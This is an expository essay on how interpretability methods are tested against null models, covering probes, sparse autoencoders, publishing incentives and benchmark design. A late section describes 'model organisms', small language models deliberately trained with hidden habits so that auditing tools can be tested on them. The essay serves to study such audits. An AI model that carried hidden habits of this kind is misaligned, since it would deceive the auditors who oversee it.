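Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always leave only one. In the two-pathway example, exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two alike can choose between them. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Biderman and colleagues note that simplicity in science means making few independent assumptions, which is different from having a short description. Counting nodes may therefore be the wrong way to measure simplicity.

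*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a better defence of simplicity by combining it with generalisation. It compares Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible maps to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The paper allows that a network may implement every algorithm that some map can align with it. But it argues that few of these algorithms explain the network, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

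The paper gives the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Simple, general algorithms are useful because they let us predict behavior in new cases like this. The paper also cites experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would answer altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

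This standard would have caught the flexible alignment maps that failed on unfamiliar names. It might not catch every parasitic feature, since the one for gender and verbs worked on new sentences of the same kind.

Scientists sometimes accept more than one explanation of the same thing. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers might also have to accept multiple explanations. This is harder to accept when an explanation serves as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in circuit analysis and traced the effects through to a statement for a regulator. It concludes that circuit evidence is not robust to changes that an analyst could reasonably defend.

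## How publishing and benchmarks let the failure return

Researchers have known since 2018 to run an explanation method on an untrained network as well as a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps that year, and two other groups did it for probes. But most of the evidence that sparse autoencoders and causal alignments can score well on random networks dates from 2025. Several critics blame the way the field publishes and rewards research. Counts of papers support some of their argument, but much of it is conjecture.

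### When researchers ran the check

| Year | Method | Comparison with an untrained or randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Saliency maps | Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights |
| 2018 | Probes | Conneau and colleagues, and Zhang and Bowman, probed untrained networks |
| 2019 | Attention weights | None in the three main papers of the debate |
| 2023 | Sparse autoencoders | Bricken and colleagues trained one on a random one-layer model |
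| 2025 | Sparse autoencoders | Heap and colleagues tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| 2025 | Causal alignments | Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm with random language models |

The 2023 row is evidence that the field did not simply forget the check. Bricken and colleagues ran it in an early paper on sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on interpreting language models, credit that paper with inspiring a wave of further work.

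The trained model also did better than the random one, but the gap narrows as models grow, so a good result on a one-layer model was weak evidence about larger ones. Some researchers may have thought the result settled the matter, though that is conjecture.

### The reviews of the 2018 paper

NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, published three reviews of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". Reviewer 1 gave it a 7 but would not have argued strongly against rejection. The reviewer said the test can identify bad explanations but not good ones, and thought optimising for it would probably help but would not take the field much further. Reviewer 2 considered both tests sound but rated the paper "marginally below acceptance" because it barely discussed its results and left out measurements that would have been easy to make. Reviewer 3 wanted the paper to cover more methods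 and recommend which ones to use, and raised the score to 8 after the authors replied.

No reviewer objected to the basic idea, and the conference accepted the paper, so this is a poor example of reviewers suppressing a negative result. Reviewer 1 was also right about the test, since Binder and colleagues later showed that pure noise does extremely well on it. Still, the remark suggests that such checks might get little credit partly because they only rule methods out, which gives researchers no score to improve.

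The reviewers anticipated several later disputes, but their questions weren't answered before publication. Reviewer 1 asked whether the implementation of guided backpropagation was correct, and a year later Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug that affected its maps. The reviewer also asked what would happen if the randomisation started at the input, which Hedström and colleagues tried in 2024. Reviewer 3 noted that a one-layer convolutional network is partly an edge detector, so edges in its explanation might be accurate. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar argument in 2021.

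### How researchers evaluate explanations

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% supported it only with examples, 58% used a quantitative test and 22% ran a user study. Quantitative testing became slightly more common over the period.

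They also list which papers used which test, among 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method. Counting the entries for four of the tests gives these totals:

| Test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with the one that domain knowledge suggests | 62 |
| Delete or add features step by step and measure the model's output | 31 |
| Randomise the model's weights | 5 |
| Train on shuffled labels | 3 |

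The three papers that shuffled labels are among the five that randomised weights. Five is probably an undercount, because some of the 361 papers came out before 2018 and Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices. Even so, researchers were far more likely to check whether an explanation looked right than whether it depended on the model.

User studies are even rarer by some counts. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers and found only 128, or 0.7%, that had tested explanations on people. They missed any study that a paper mentioned only in its main text, which may explain much of the gap between their figure and Nauta and colleagues' 22%.

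More user studies would not necessarily expose an insensitive method. Suh and colleagues complain that many evaluations only asked people whether they found something explainable. An outline of a bird could pass that test whether or not the network was trained. A user study is more informative if people must do a task that depends on the model, such as finding a fault in it.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these surveys. The researchers had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three major machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they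 agreed with the language model 88% of the time. They did not count randomisation tests separately, so we can't tell from the survey whether null models have become more common since 2020.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular and 10 because rigorous research supported it; they could give more than one reason. Five had not checked their explanations and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The sample is small and mostly academic, but the answers suggest that published evidence of a method's failure may have limited influence on which methods people use.

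They conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between what explanations are for and how researchers test and use them, rather than a lack of awareness. Their survey gives some reason to doubt this, because 15 of the 34 respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

### Attractive examples

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame the field's reliance on intuition, especially on pictures that make people feel they understand. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to images of random static. A popular technique generates the image that should activate a neuron most strongly, but for this neuron it may produce a plain grey square. Someone who saw only the square would misjudge what the neuron detects.

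Their account fits saliency maps well. People accepted guided backpropagation's maps because they looked convincing, and a third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey offered only examples as evidence. Leavitt and Morcos add that some critics of saliency maps used the faults they found to design better methods, which turned out to have serious limitations too.

It fits the later cases less well, because probe accuracy, interchange intervention accuracy and auto-interpretability scores are numbers rather than pictures. Leavitt and Morcos had recommended quantifying results, to protect against misleading pictures, and comparing them with a meaningful baseline. Researchers seem to have adopted the first recommendation more readily than the second, though baseline comparisons would have exposed many of the insensitive scores.

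Evidence conflicts on whether newer research is more rigorous. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic work, which studies a network's internal computations, more often states hypotheses that an experiment could refute. But Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examined ten such papers and found no full test of falsifiability in any. Five used a score, such as how well a circuit matches the model, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it.

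Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and only one person coded them. They list Bricken and colleagues' paper as having no falsifiability test, although it includes a control with a random model. That control may not count under their rules, which concern causal claims. A score of zero out of ten therefore does not mean that all ten papers lacked controls.

### Speculation presented as explanation

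*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a general problem in machine learning, where researchers guess why something works and later papers repeat the guess as fact. Its example is batch normalisation, a technique that helps networks train. The paper that introduced the technique said it reduces "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of activations during training, but never specified how to measure the change. A later paper called the shift a well-known obstacle to training, although other work suggested that the original explanation might be wrong.

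Researchers make a similar leap when they conclude that a network uses tense because a probe can read it.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise papers that change several things at once without testing which change mattered. In one case, researchers had credited a series of improvements to new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning of the training settings. Lipton and Steinhardt say that peer review rewards technical novelty, which may encourage this practice. They also suggest rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers and short-term incentives as causes, but label these suggestions speculation.

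Weak controls are still common outside explanation research. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models and found that only four mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread across runs. Reading a paper may not reveal such problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) ran the code behind a set of interpretability studies, some by people and some by AI agents. Over 90% of the tasks it evaluated had at least one reproducibility failure, mostly because of runtime errors.

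If the whole field has weak controls, something else must explain why the consequences are so serious for explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues plausibly suggest that in the rest of deep learning, researchers could often tell from improved predictions that a method worked before they understood why, while explanation research has no equally clear sign of progress. Batch normalisation can still help a network train if the theory behind it is wrong, but a false explanation of a network usually fails to serve its only purpose.

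### Leaderboards and negative results

A leaderboard could make the problem worse if it ranks methods only by their scores on trained models. Suppose autoencoder A scores 0.90 on a trained model and 0.88 on one with random weights, while autoencoder B scores 0.80 and 0.50. The leaderboard would put A first, although B's score depends much more on what the model learned.

SAEBench makes it easy to compare autoencoders by their benchmark scores. According to *Explainability in Practice* (2025), it covers eight metrics and hundreds of trained autoencoders. Chanin showed that two of its scores can rate an untrained autoencoder above a trained one, so these comparisons can mislead. But that doesn't show that researchers designed worse autoencoders to raise their scores, or that they left out null models because the benchmark didn't require them. Leaderboards also can't explain the early failures,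 since the pictures attracted people to guided backpropagation, and SAEBench came after the first influential papers on sparse autoencoders.

The idea that negative results get too little credit is also mostly conjecture. It fits the high share of papers that propose new methods, but several of the best-known papers in this area report negative results, including "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" and "Attention is not Explanation". Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

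It is more convincing to claim only that researchers have less to gain from a control that might undermine their own method than from a paper showing that someone else's fails. Lin and Liu's small audit fits this. Only two of the ten papers clearly separated a good score from evidence for a causal claim, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

### Two communities studying language models

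Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied language models with little contact with each other. One came from natural language processing (NLP) and had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The other, the mechanistic interpretability community, began with work on image models at OpenAI. Some of those researchers moved to Anthropic, and the focus shifted to language models in 2021. The community drew many people worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023, it shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops.

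NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. A popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials often started their language model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022, after the main disputes over probes and attention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account and adds the newcomers' reply that their detailed focus on mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

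This could explain why some old mistakes came back. A large probe can memorise random labels, and a flexible alignment map can supply an algorithm the network lacks, so anyone who knew about the first problem had reason to expect the second. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders, including the lack of causal evidence.

The newcomers did know about the problems with saliency maps. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", has said he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were facing growing scepticism. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, then ran their own random-network control. People may have taken the 2018 result as a reason to avoid saliency maps rather than to test every new method in the same way.

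The check also failed to spread within a single community. The 2018 work on probing untrained networks and the 2019 attention debate both came from NLP, yet the main papers in that debate didn't use the check. So the division between communities can't be the whole explanation. That division is well documented, but its effect on the use of controls is not.

### Reforms in brain imaging and psychology

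The closest precedent is in brain imaging, where the share of studies that didn't correct for multiple comparisons fell from at least a quarter in 2008 to about 10% within a few years. The dead salmon study may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its influence from that of other criticism at the time. The drop also doesn't show whether more of the findings were true.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2016 showing that statistical procedures widely used in brain imaging still produced too many false positives. In a 2020 study, research groups that analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question got different results.

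After many published findings in psychology failed to replicate, researchers in the field began to preregister studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Some journals introduced registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to accept the study before anyone knows the results. Researchers also used larger samples and explicitly corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists these reforms as a precedent for AI but gives no figures for their effect, so it doesn't show how much similar reforms would help.

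Registered reports would address the narrower worry about negative results, because researchers could still publish when their own controls came out badly. Brain imaging had an easier problem in one respect, because the missing corrections were standard and a reviewer could look for them in the methods section. With explanation methods, a reviewer who asks for a null model also has to decide which one is suitable and how much the results should differ, and researchers still disagree about both.

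## Rules of design that would catch or prevent the failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general procedure for comparing a trained model with null models, and other recent papers suggest rules for designing methods and benchmarks. Each rule would have caught some earlier failures, but a determined researcher could get around it.

### The test against null models

The procedure in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works for any method that produces a score:

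1. Run the method on the trained model and record the score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's match with the full network.
2. Build B null models, for example B copies of the architecture with different random weights.
3. Run the method on each null model with the same settings and record those scores too.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null scores at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1).

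Suppose a probe reads a property from a trained network with 81% accuracy. We train the same probe on each of 20 random networks, and it scores 81% or more on two of them. The p-value is then (1 + 2) / (20 + 1) = 3/21, or about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The score is therefore little evidence that training made the property readable, even if guessing would score only 50%.

The formula treats the trained model as one of 21 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would be in the top three with probability 3/21. The smallest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048), however far ahead the trained model is. With 100 null models, the minimum is about 0.0099.

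Testing each layer of a 12-layer network separately requires many more null models. The simplest correction for 12 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 1/240, which takes at least 239 null models to reach. Using the best result across all layers as the single score, for both the trained model and the null models, requires fewer null models.

This test would have caught the probes that detected altered sentences equally well in trained and untrained networks, and many of the auto-interpretability scores. It wouldn't have directly caught guided backpropagation, which failed because its pictures stayed the same. Catching that requires comparing the pictures, which is a separate test that pure noise can pass.

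The compute needed for null models depends on the explanation method. Methods applied after training don't require retraining the model, and some null models need only one extra run of the network. Sparse autoencoders take more compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each of theirs, so 20 null autoencoders of that size would take about ten days.

### Choosing the null

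The easiest way to game the test is to choose a convenient null model. The table lists the main null models and what a researcher can conclude from each if the trained model scores clearly higher.

| Null | What it preserves | What a clearly higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The input and the architecture | The result depends on something the model learned |
| Word vectors kept, layers above them random | The input, the architecture and the learned word vectors | The layers add something to the word vectors |
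| One block of layers random | Everything the other blocks learned | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | All the information, including distances and angles | The result depends on which individual units carry the information |
| Labels shuffled | The trained model's activations | The activations are related to the property at all |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the model learned early in training | The result depends on later training |

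A rotation mixes the numbers in an activation without losing any information, so a linear probe should score about the same before and after. Rotation is therefore a poor null for a probe, but a good one for a claim about single neurons. A probe that scores higher on real labels than on shuffled ones has found a real relation, but probes on untrained networks can find one too. An early checkpoint may already have learned the property, so if it scores the same as the final model, that doesn't mean training was irrelevant.

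Repeated runs of one training stage, with different random seeds, are a suitable null for claims about what that stage did. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model before and after fine-tuning, using a map of which autoencoder latents are active together. Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed were more than half as far apart as either was from the original model, so the paper uses repeated runs as the null. The original model was still 17.8 standard deviations outside the range of those runs, but with only four runs the p-value can't be below 1/5, just as it can't be below 1/21 with 20 null models.

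They also had to withdraw a finding because of their hardware. With another training method, the number of runs outside the range had risen from 0 to 2 to 4 out of 4 as training went on. When they rebuilt all the maps on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3. A null model needs the same treatment as the trained model in every respect, including easily overlooked ones such as the type of GPU.

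### A null that is too easy

A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation. It takes a position x and a time t and returns a quantity such as temperature, and training penalises it for violating the equation. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders and linear probes to look for physical quantities in these networks' hidden layers.

One null shuffles each quantity's values across the grid of positions and times. Every quantity passed this test easily. Temperatures at neighbouring points are nearly equal, and shuffling destroys this smoothness. Any network, trained or not, computes smooth functions of x and t, so its activations will match a smooth quantity much better than a shuffled one.

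Patil and colleagues compared each network with five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. A quantity passed if the network's score was above the 95th percentile of the comparison networks' scores. Only 13 of 25 quantities passed with the best autoencoder latent, and 16 passed with a probe on the whole layer.

The strongest results were for the separate terms of an equation. In a network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes how shock waves form, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks stayed below 0.08. Nothing would lead a network that hadn't learned the equation to represent that term.

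A network can also fail this test because the features being probed are too easy to recover. In this study, the solution of the heat equation is a smooth bump, and probes recovered its main features almost perfectly from every network. The comparison could therefore hardly show that the heat network had learned its solution, even though it had done so to within 0.1%.

One misleading result passed even the harder null. A network for a fast-moving wave failed to learn the wave's equation, with an error of 98%, yet its autoencoder latents beat the null on all four quantities tested. One latent matched one of these quantities, x − 30t, with a correlation of 0.96. But x − 30t depends almost entirely on t, and the correlation was −0.04 once Patil and colleagues accounted for t, so the latent was only tracking time.

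### Reporting the gain over the null

Papers should report both the trained model's score and how far it exceeds the null scores. This would have corrected the impression that a language model's layers build most of its geographical information.

Chen and colleagues mapped a language model and found that the top 1% of active latents in one layer received 42.7% of the total connection weight. The weight was just as concentrated in the original model, before reinforcement learning, so the increase from that training was close to zero. A researcher who looked only at the model after reinforcement learning could mistake the concentration for an effect of the training.

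Reporting the gain takes no extra work once the null scores exist, but it gives researchers a reason to prefer a null that scores badly. For sparse autoencoders, saved untrained models made a weaker null than models with redrawn weights. Heap and colleagues therefore ask for a "strong" null model. A paper should describe how the null was built and report its score separately, so that readers can see whether the gain comes from a good result or a weak null.

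Gains also shrink near the top of a scale. If the null already scores 0.99 out of 1, the trained model can't gain more than 0.01, whatever it has learned. In that case, a harder task is more useful than a more precise comparison.

### A baseline that sees only the input

A null model shows how well a method does without a trained network. A second baseline can show how well someone could do without looking inside any network. This could be an edge detector for a saliency map, and for a verbalizer it is a language model that reads the original text. Both comparisons would have exposed a problem. On several published tests, the language model did as well as a trained verbalizer.

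Patil and colleagues also tried to predict each term of three equations with a baseline formula that used only position, time and the network's output. For the advection terms, which describe how a flow carries something along, the formula reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.96, so the probe's near-perfect score on the hidden layer added little. For the diffusion terms, the formula reached only 0.36 to 0.70, compared with about 0.99 for the probe. The hidden layer therefore seems to represent diffusion in a form that isn't available from the output.

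This baseline usually takes few resources, but researchers can easily make it too weak, for example by using a small language model or a careless prompt. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is only indicative, because the formula had 20 terms and the probe could use 128 numbers. It would help if someone other than the method's inventors built the baseline.

A baseline that uses one word at a time also doesn't capture everything an untrained network contributes, such as the mixing of neighbouring words that helped probes identify parts of speech, so the two comparisons work best together.

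### Limiting what the explainer can supply

A less powerful explainer is less able to produce the answer on its own. Linear alignment maps would have prevented most of the perfect alignments with untrained language models, and smaller probes would have memorised fewer random labels. But both may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

Researchers can also adjust the restriction on an explainer's power until the result looks right, since there is no agreed way to measure that power. Publishing the scores for several sizes of explainer, on both trained and random networks, would make this harder. Readers could then see whether the trained network does well at any size where the random one doesn't.

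Reducing a verbalizer's size might only make its sentences worse. A more informative test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't, as in the experiment with invented people. Limits also don't rule out parasitic features, which even linear maps can create.

### Predicting interventions in advance

Another rule is to test whether an explanation predicts the effects of changes to the model or its input that weren't used to find it. This would have caught both the flexible alignment maps and the circuits that worked on only one version of a task.

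The result depends on which interventions researchers choose. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that they state this choice in advance as a probability distribution. If an explanation has ten variables and each test swaps each variable with probability 0.1, a test changes one variable on average. At probability 0.5, it changes five on average. An explanation that is right 95% of the time at 0.1 might do much worse at 0.5, so the two scores support different claims.

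Asiaee also calculates how many tests a claim needs. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where n is the number of tests, ε the margin of error and δ the accepted probability of being wrong. With δ at 0.05, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. Intervals that adapt to how much the results vary reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

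The simple bound assumes that researchers fix the number of tests beforehand. In practice they often watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good, or go looking for failures. Asiaee derives intervals that remain valid in both situations. For example, if a researcher picks a suspected failure four times as often as the stated distribution would, its result counts a quarter as much, so the search for failures doesn't distort the average.

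Researchers can also preregister their predictions. Patil and colleagues stored five predictions and the scoring code before they trained networks on three new equations. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual items passed. One prediction was that a quantity any network can represent would not beat the null by the required margin. This checked that the test wasn't too lenient.

Some of their other advance predictions failed. They expected that removing a latent aligned with a physical quantity would make a network violate its equation more than removing a comparable latent would, but for one equation the opposite happened. They also note that they wrote the predictions themselves after developing the analysis, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Researchers can game preregistration by predicting only what they are already sure of.

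### Testing on models with known mechanisms

Null models show whether a method finds things that aren't there. Researchers also need to test whether it can find a real mechanism, which requires a model whose mechanism they already know. They can compile a program into a transformer, as in two of the six circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, or generate artificial activations from known directions.

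Korznikov and colleagues repeated their artificial test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with more realistic, correlated features. With 20 latents active at a time, BatchTopK autoencoders explained 80% of the variance, but the average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one was only 0.32. TopK autoencoders explained 90%, with an average cosine of 0.64. Explained variance again reflected little of the difference in how well the autoencoders recovered the true directions.

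These artificial cases are much simpler than a real language model, so researchers also train ordinary language models to have a particular hidden habit and test whether a method can find it. These models are called model organisms. Some of the best evidence for verbalizers comes from tests on them, including the secret-word tests and the auditing game.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the results depend heavily on how researchers build the test model. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

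Most of these methods added the habit after the model's normal training. One added it during the model's original preference training, in which a model learns to prefer one answer to another. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. Szablewski and colleagues also made copies by training a fresh model of a different design on answers from a model with the habit. The table shows how often activation oracles led an investigator to identify the right habit.

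| How the model acquired its habit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Direct: as part of the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Copied from a directly trained model | 16.3% |
| Copied from a model given extra preference training | 6.0% |

The same oracle could look fairly good or almost useless, depending on which of these groups a benchmark was built from. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one habit to another, and sometimes between the two base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain most of the variation.

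Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the extra training data may have an unnatural style that the methods pick up. A copy learns the habit from ordinary-looking answers, so it doesn't inherit that style. If they are right, some successes on purpose-built models partly reflect traces of artificial training. The oracle's output would still depend on the model, but that dependence wouldn't help with a habit that arose naturally.

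The models had only about a billion parameters and their habits were harmless, so the effect may differ in larger models with more serious faults. Most of the successful methods also compared the altered model with its original, which an auditor of a real model may not have. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks build each test model in several ways, match how strongly the models show the habit, and include copies, which take much less compute than repeating the original training. Otherwise, a method's inventors could report only the test models on which it works.

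### Building explanations from the weights

A more ambitious approach builds the explanation out of the model's weights. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of simple pieces. Suppose a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 3x₂). One piece of its weights doubles x₁ and another triples x₂. If x₂ is zero for a particular input, we can remove the second piece without changing the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. They want the pieces to meet four conditions:

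- The pieces add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output the same.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Under the third condition, two pieces that cancel each other both count as needed. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they remove random amounts of the unneeded pieces during training and also search for the most damaging removals. The first version of the approach, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, estimated importance from gradients, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which replaced it.

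The final decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The last column below shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
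| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

So the decomposition is incomplete, though the small pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour. It also held up only against a limited search for damaging removals. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable.

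If a decomposition's pieces must add up to the network's weights, the explanation can't stay the same when the weights change. This prevents the fault of guided backpropagation. A score can still be insensitive, because a random network's weights can also be written as a sum of pieces. People interpret the pieces partly from the texts on which they are active, and such descriptions have worked on random networks before, so the decomposition would still need a comparison with a null model.

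It doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In the two-pathway example, calling A needed and B unneeded meets the third condition, and so does the reverse. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes parameter decompositions as otherwise non-unique, and ties each piece to the activation features it reads or writes to try to narrow the choice. The paper demonstrates this on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model.

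The other obstacle is that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of computation, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version separates out only the pieces that handle chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. For one kind of computer code, it needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach more or less ready for larger models. A commenter there doubts that transformers are sparse enough for it, but allows that small ones might be.

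### Leaderboards and reviewers' checklists

A leaderboard could show each method's score on a null model beside its score on the trained one. For sparse autoencoders, it could also include an untrained autoencoder, which would have made it obvious that an untrained one can score better than a trained one on two SAEBench metrics.

Korznikov and colleagues propose a protocol for anyone introducing a new autoencoder. The researcher trains three partly random versions with the same data and settings, then evaluates them on every metric used to support the new design. The researcher repeats this with several random seeds where possible and reports the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into one pass or fail. At 12 hours each, the three extra autoencoders would take about 36 hours of GPU time for one seed. Many groups could spare that much, though using several seeds and layers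 would multiply it.

Developers would also start optimising for a permanent null entry. A method could check whether a network's weights look random and return nonsense if they do, which would give it a large gap without explaining the trained network any better. Organisers could make this harder by keeping some null models secret and by including networks trained on other tasks, as Patil and colleagues did.

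Conferences could ask whether an explanation method was compared with a null model, meaning one that has learned nothing. The NeurIPS checklist attached to Korznikov and colleagues' paper has 16 questions, on topics such as error bars, computing resources and limitations, but none is about this comparison. Adding one for papers on explanation methods would take very little effort, and authors with a good reason to omit the comparison could give it there.

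*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) suggests guidelines that include running a method on null baselines and checking that its results get worse. It proposes developing the guidelines on a public platform where researchers could post critiques, replications and negative results at any time after a paper appears. It cites as a precedent the reporting rules in biology that specify the minimum information a study of gene activity must provide.

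They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Authors may tick a box after using the easiest null available, and a reviewer who reads only the paper may not notice. *The Story is Not the Science* gives an example of what rerunning the work can reveal. The documentation for one circuit said the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but when checked, the circuit performed at −4.2% of the baseline. Rerunning code takes more effort than reading a checklist, but AI agents can now do part of it.

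### The objection that null tests are a low bar

Passing a null test proves little, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false findings "a low bar". Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly right. Comparing the results with random networks would probably not have settled the dispute, because both studies described something in a trained model.

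*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to go beyond a null test and state which questions about the model their explanation should answer, how often it gets them wrong, and how much it changes with the data or random seed. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, or at least describe the set. These demands are harder to meet than a null test, and it may be impossible to list every explanation that fits a large network.

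That is a good reason to do more than a null test, but not to skip it, since several widely used scores have failed even that. A null test is less suitable for early exploratory work, where researchers are looking for ideas and haven't yet claimed any are true.

Others prefer to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. This avoids some arguments about what a true explanation is, but the task also needs a control. If an auditor finds a model's fault using an explanation, we still need to know how often the same auditor would find it without one.
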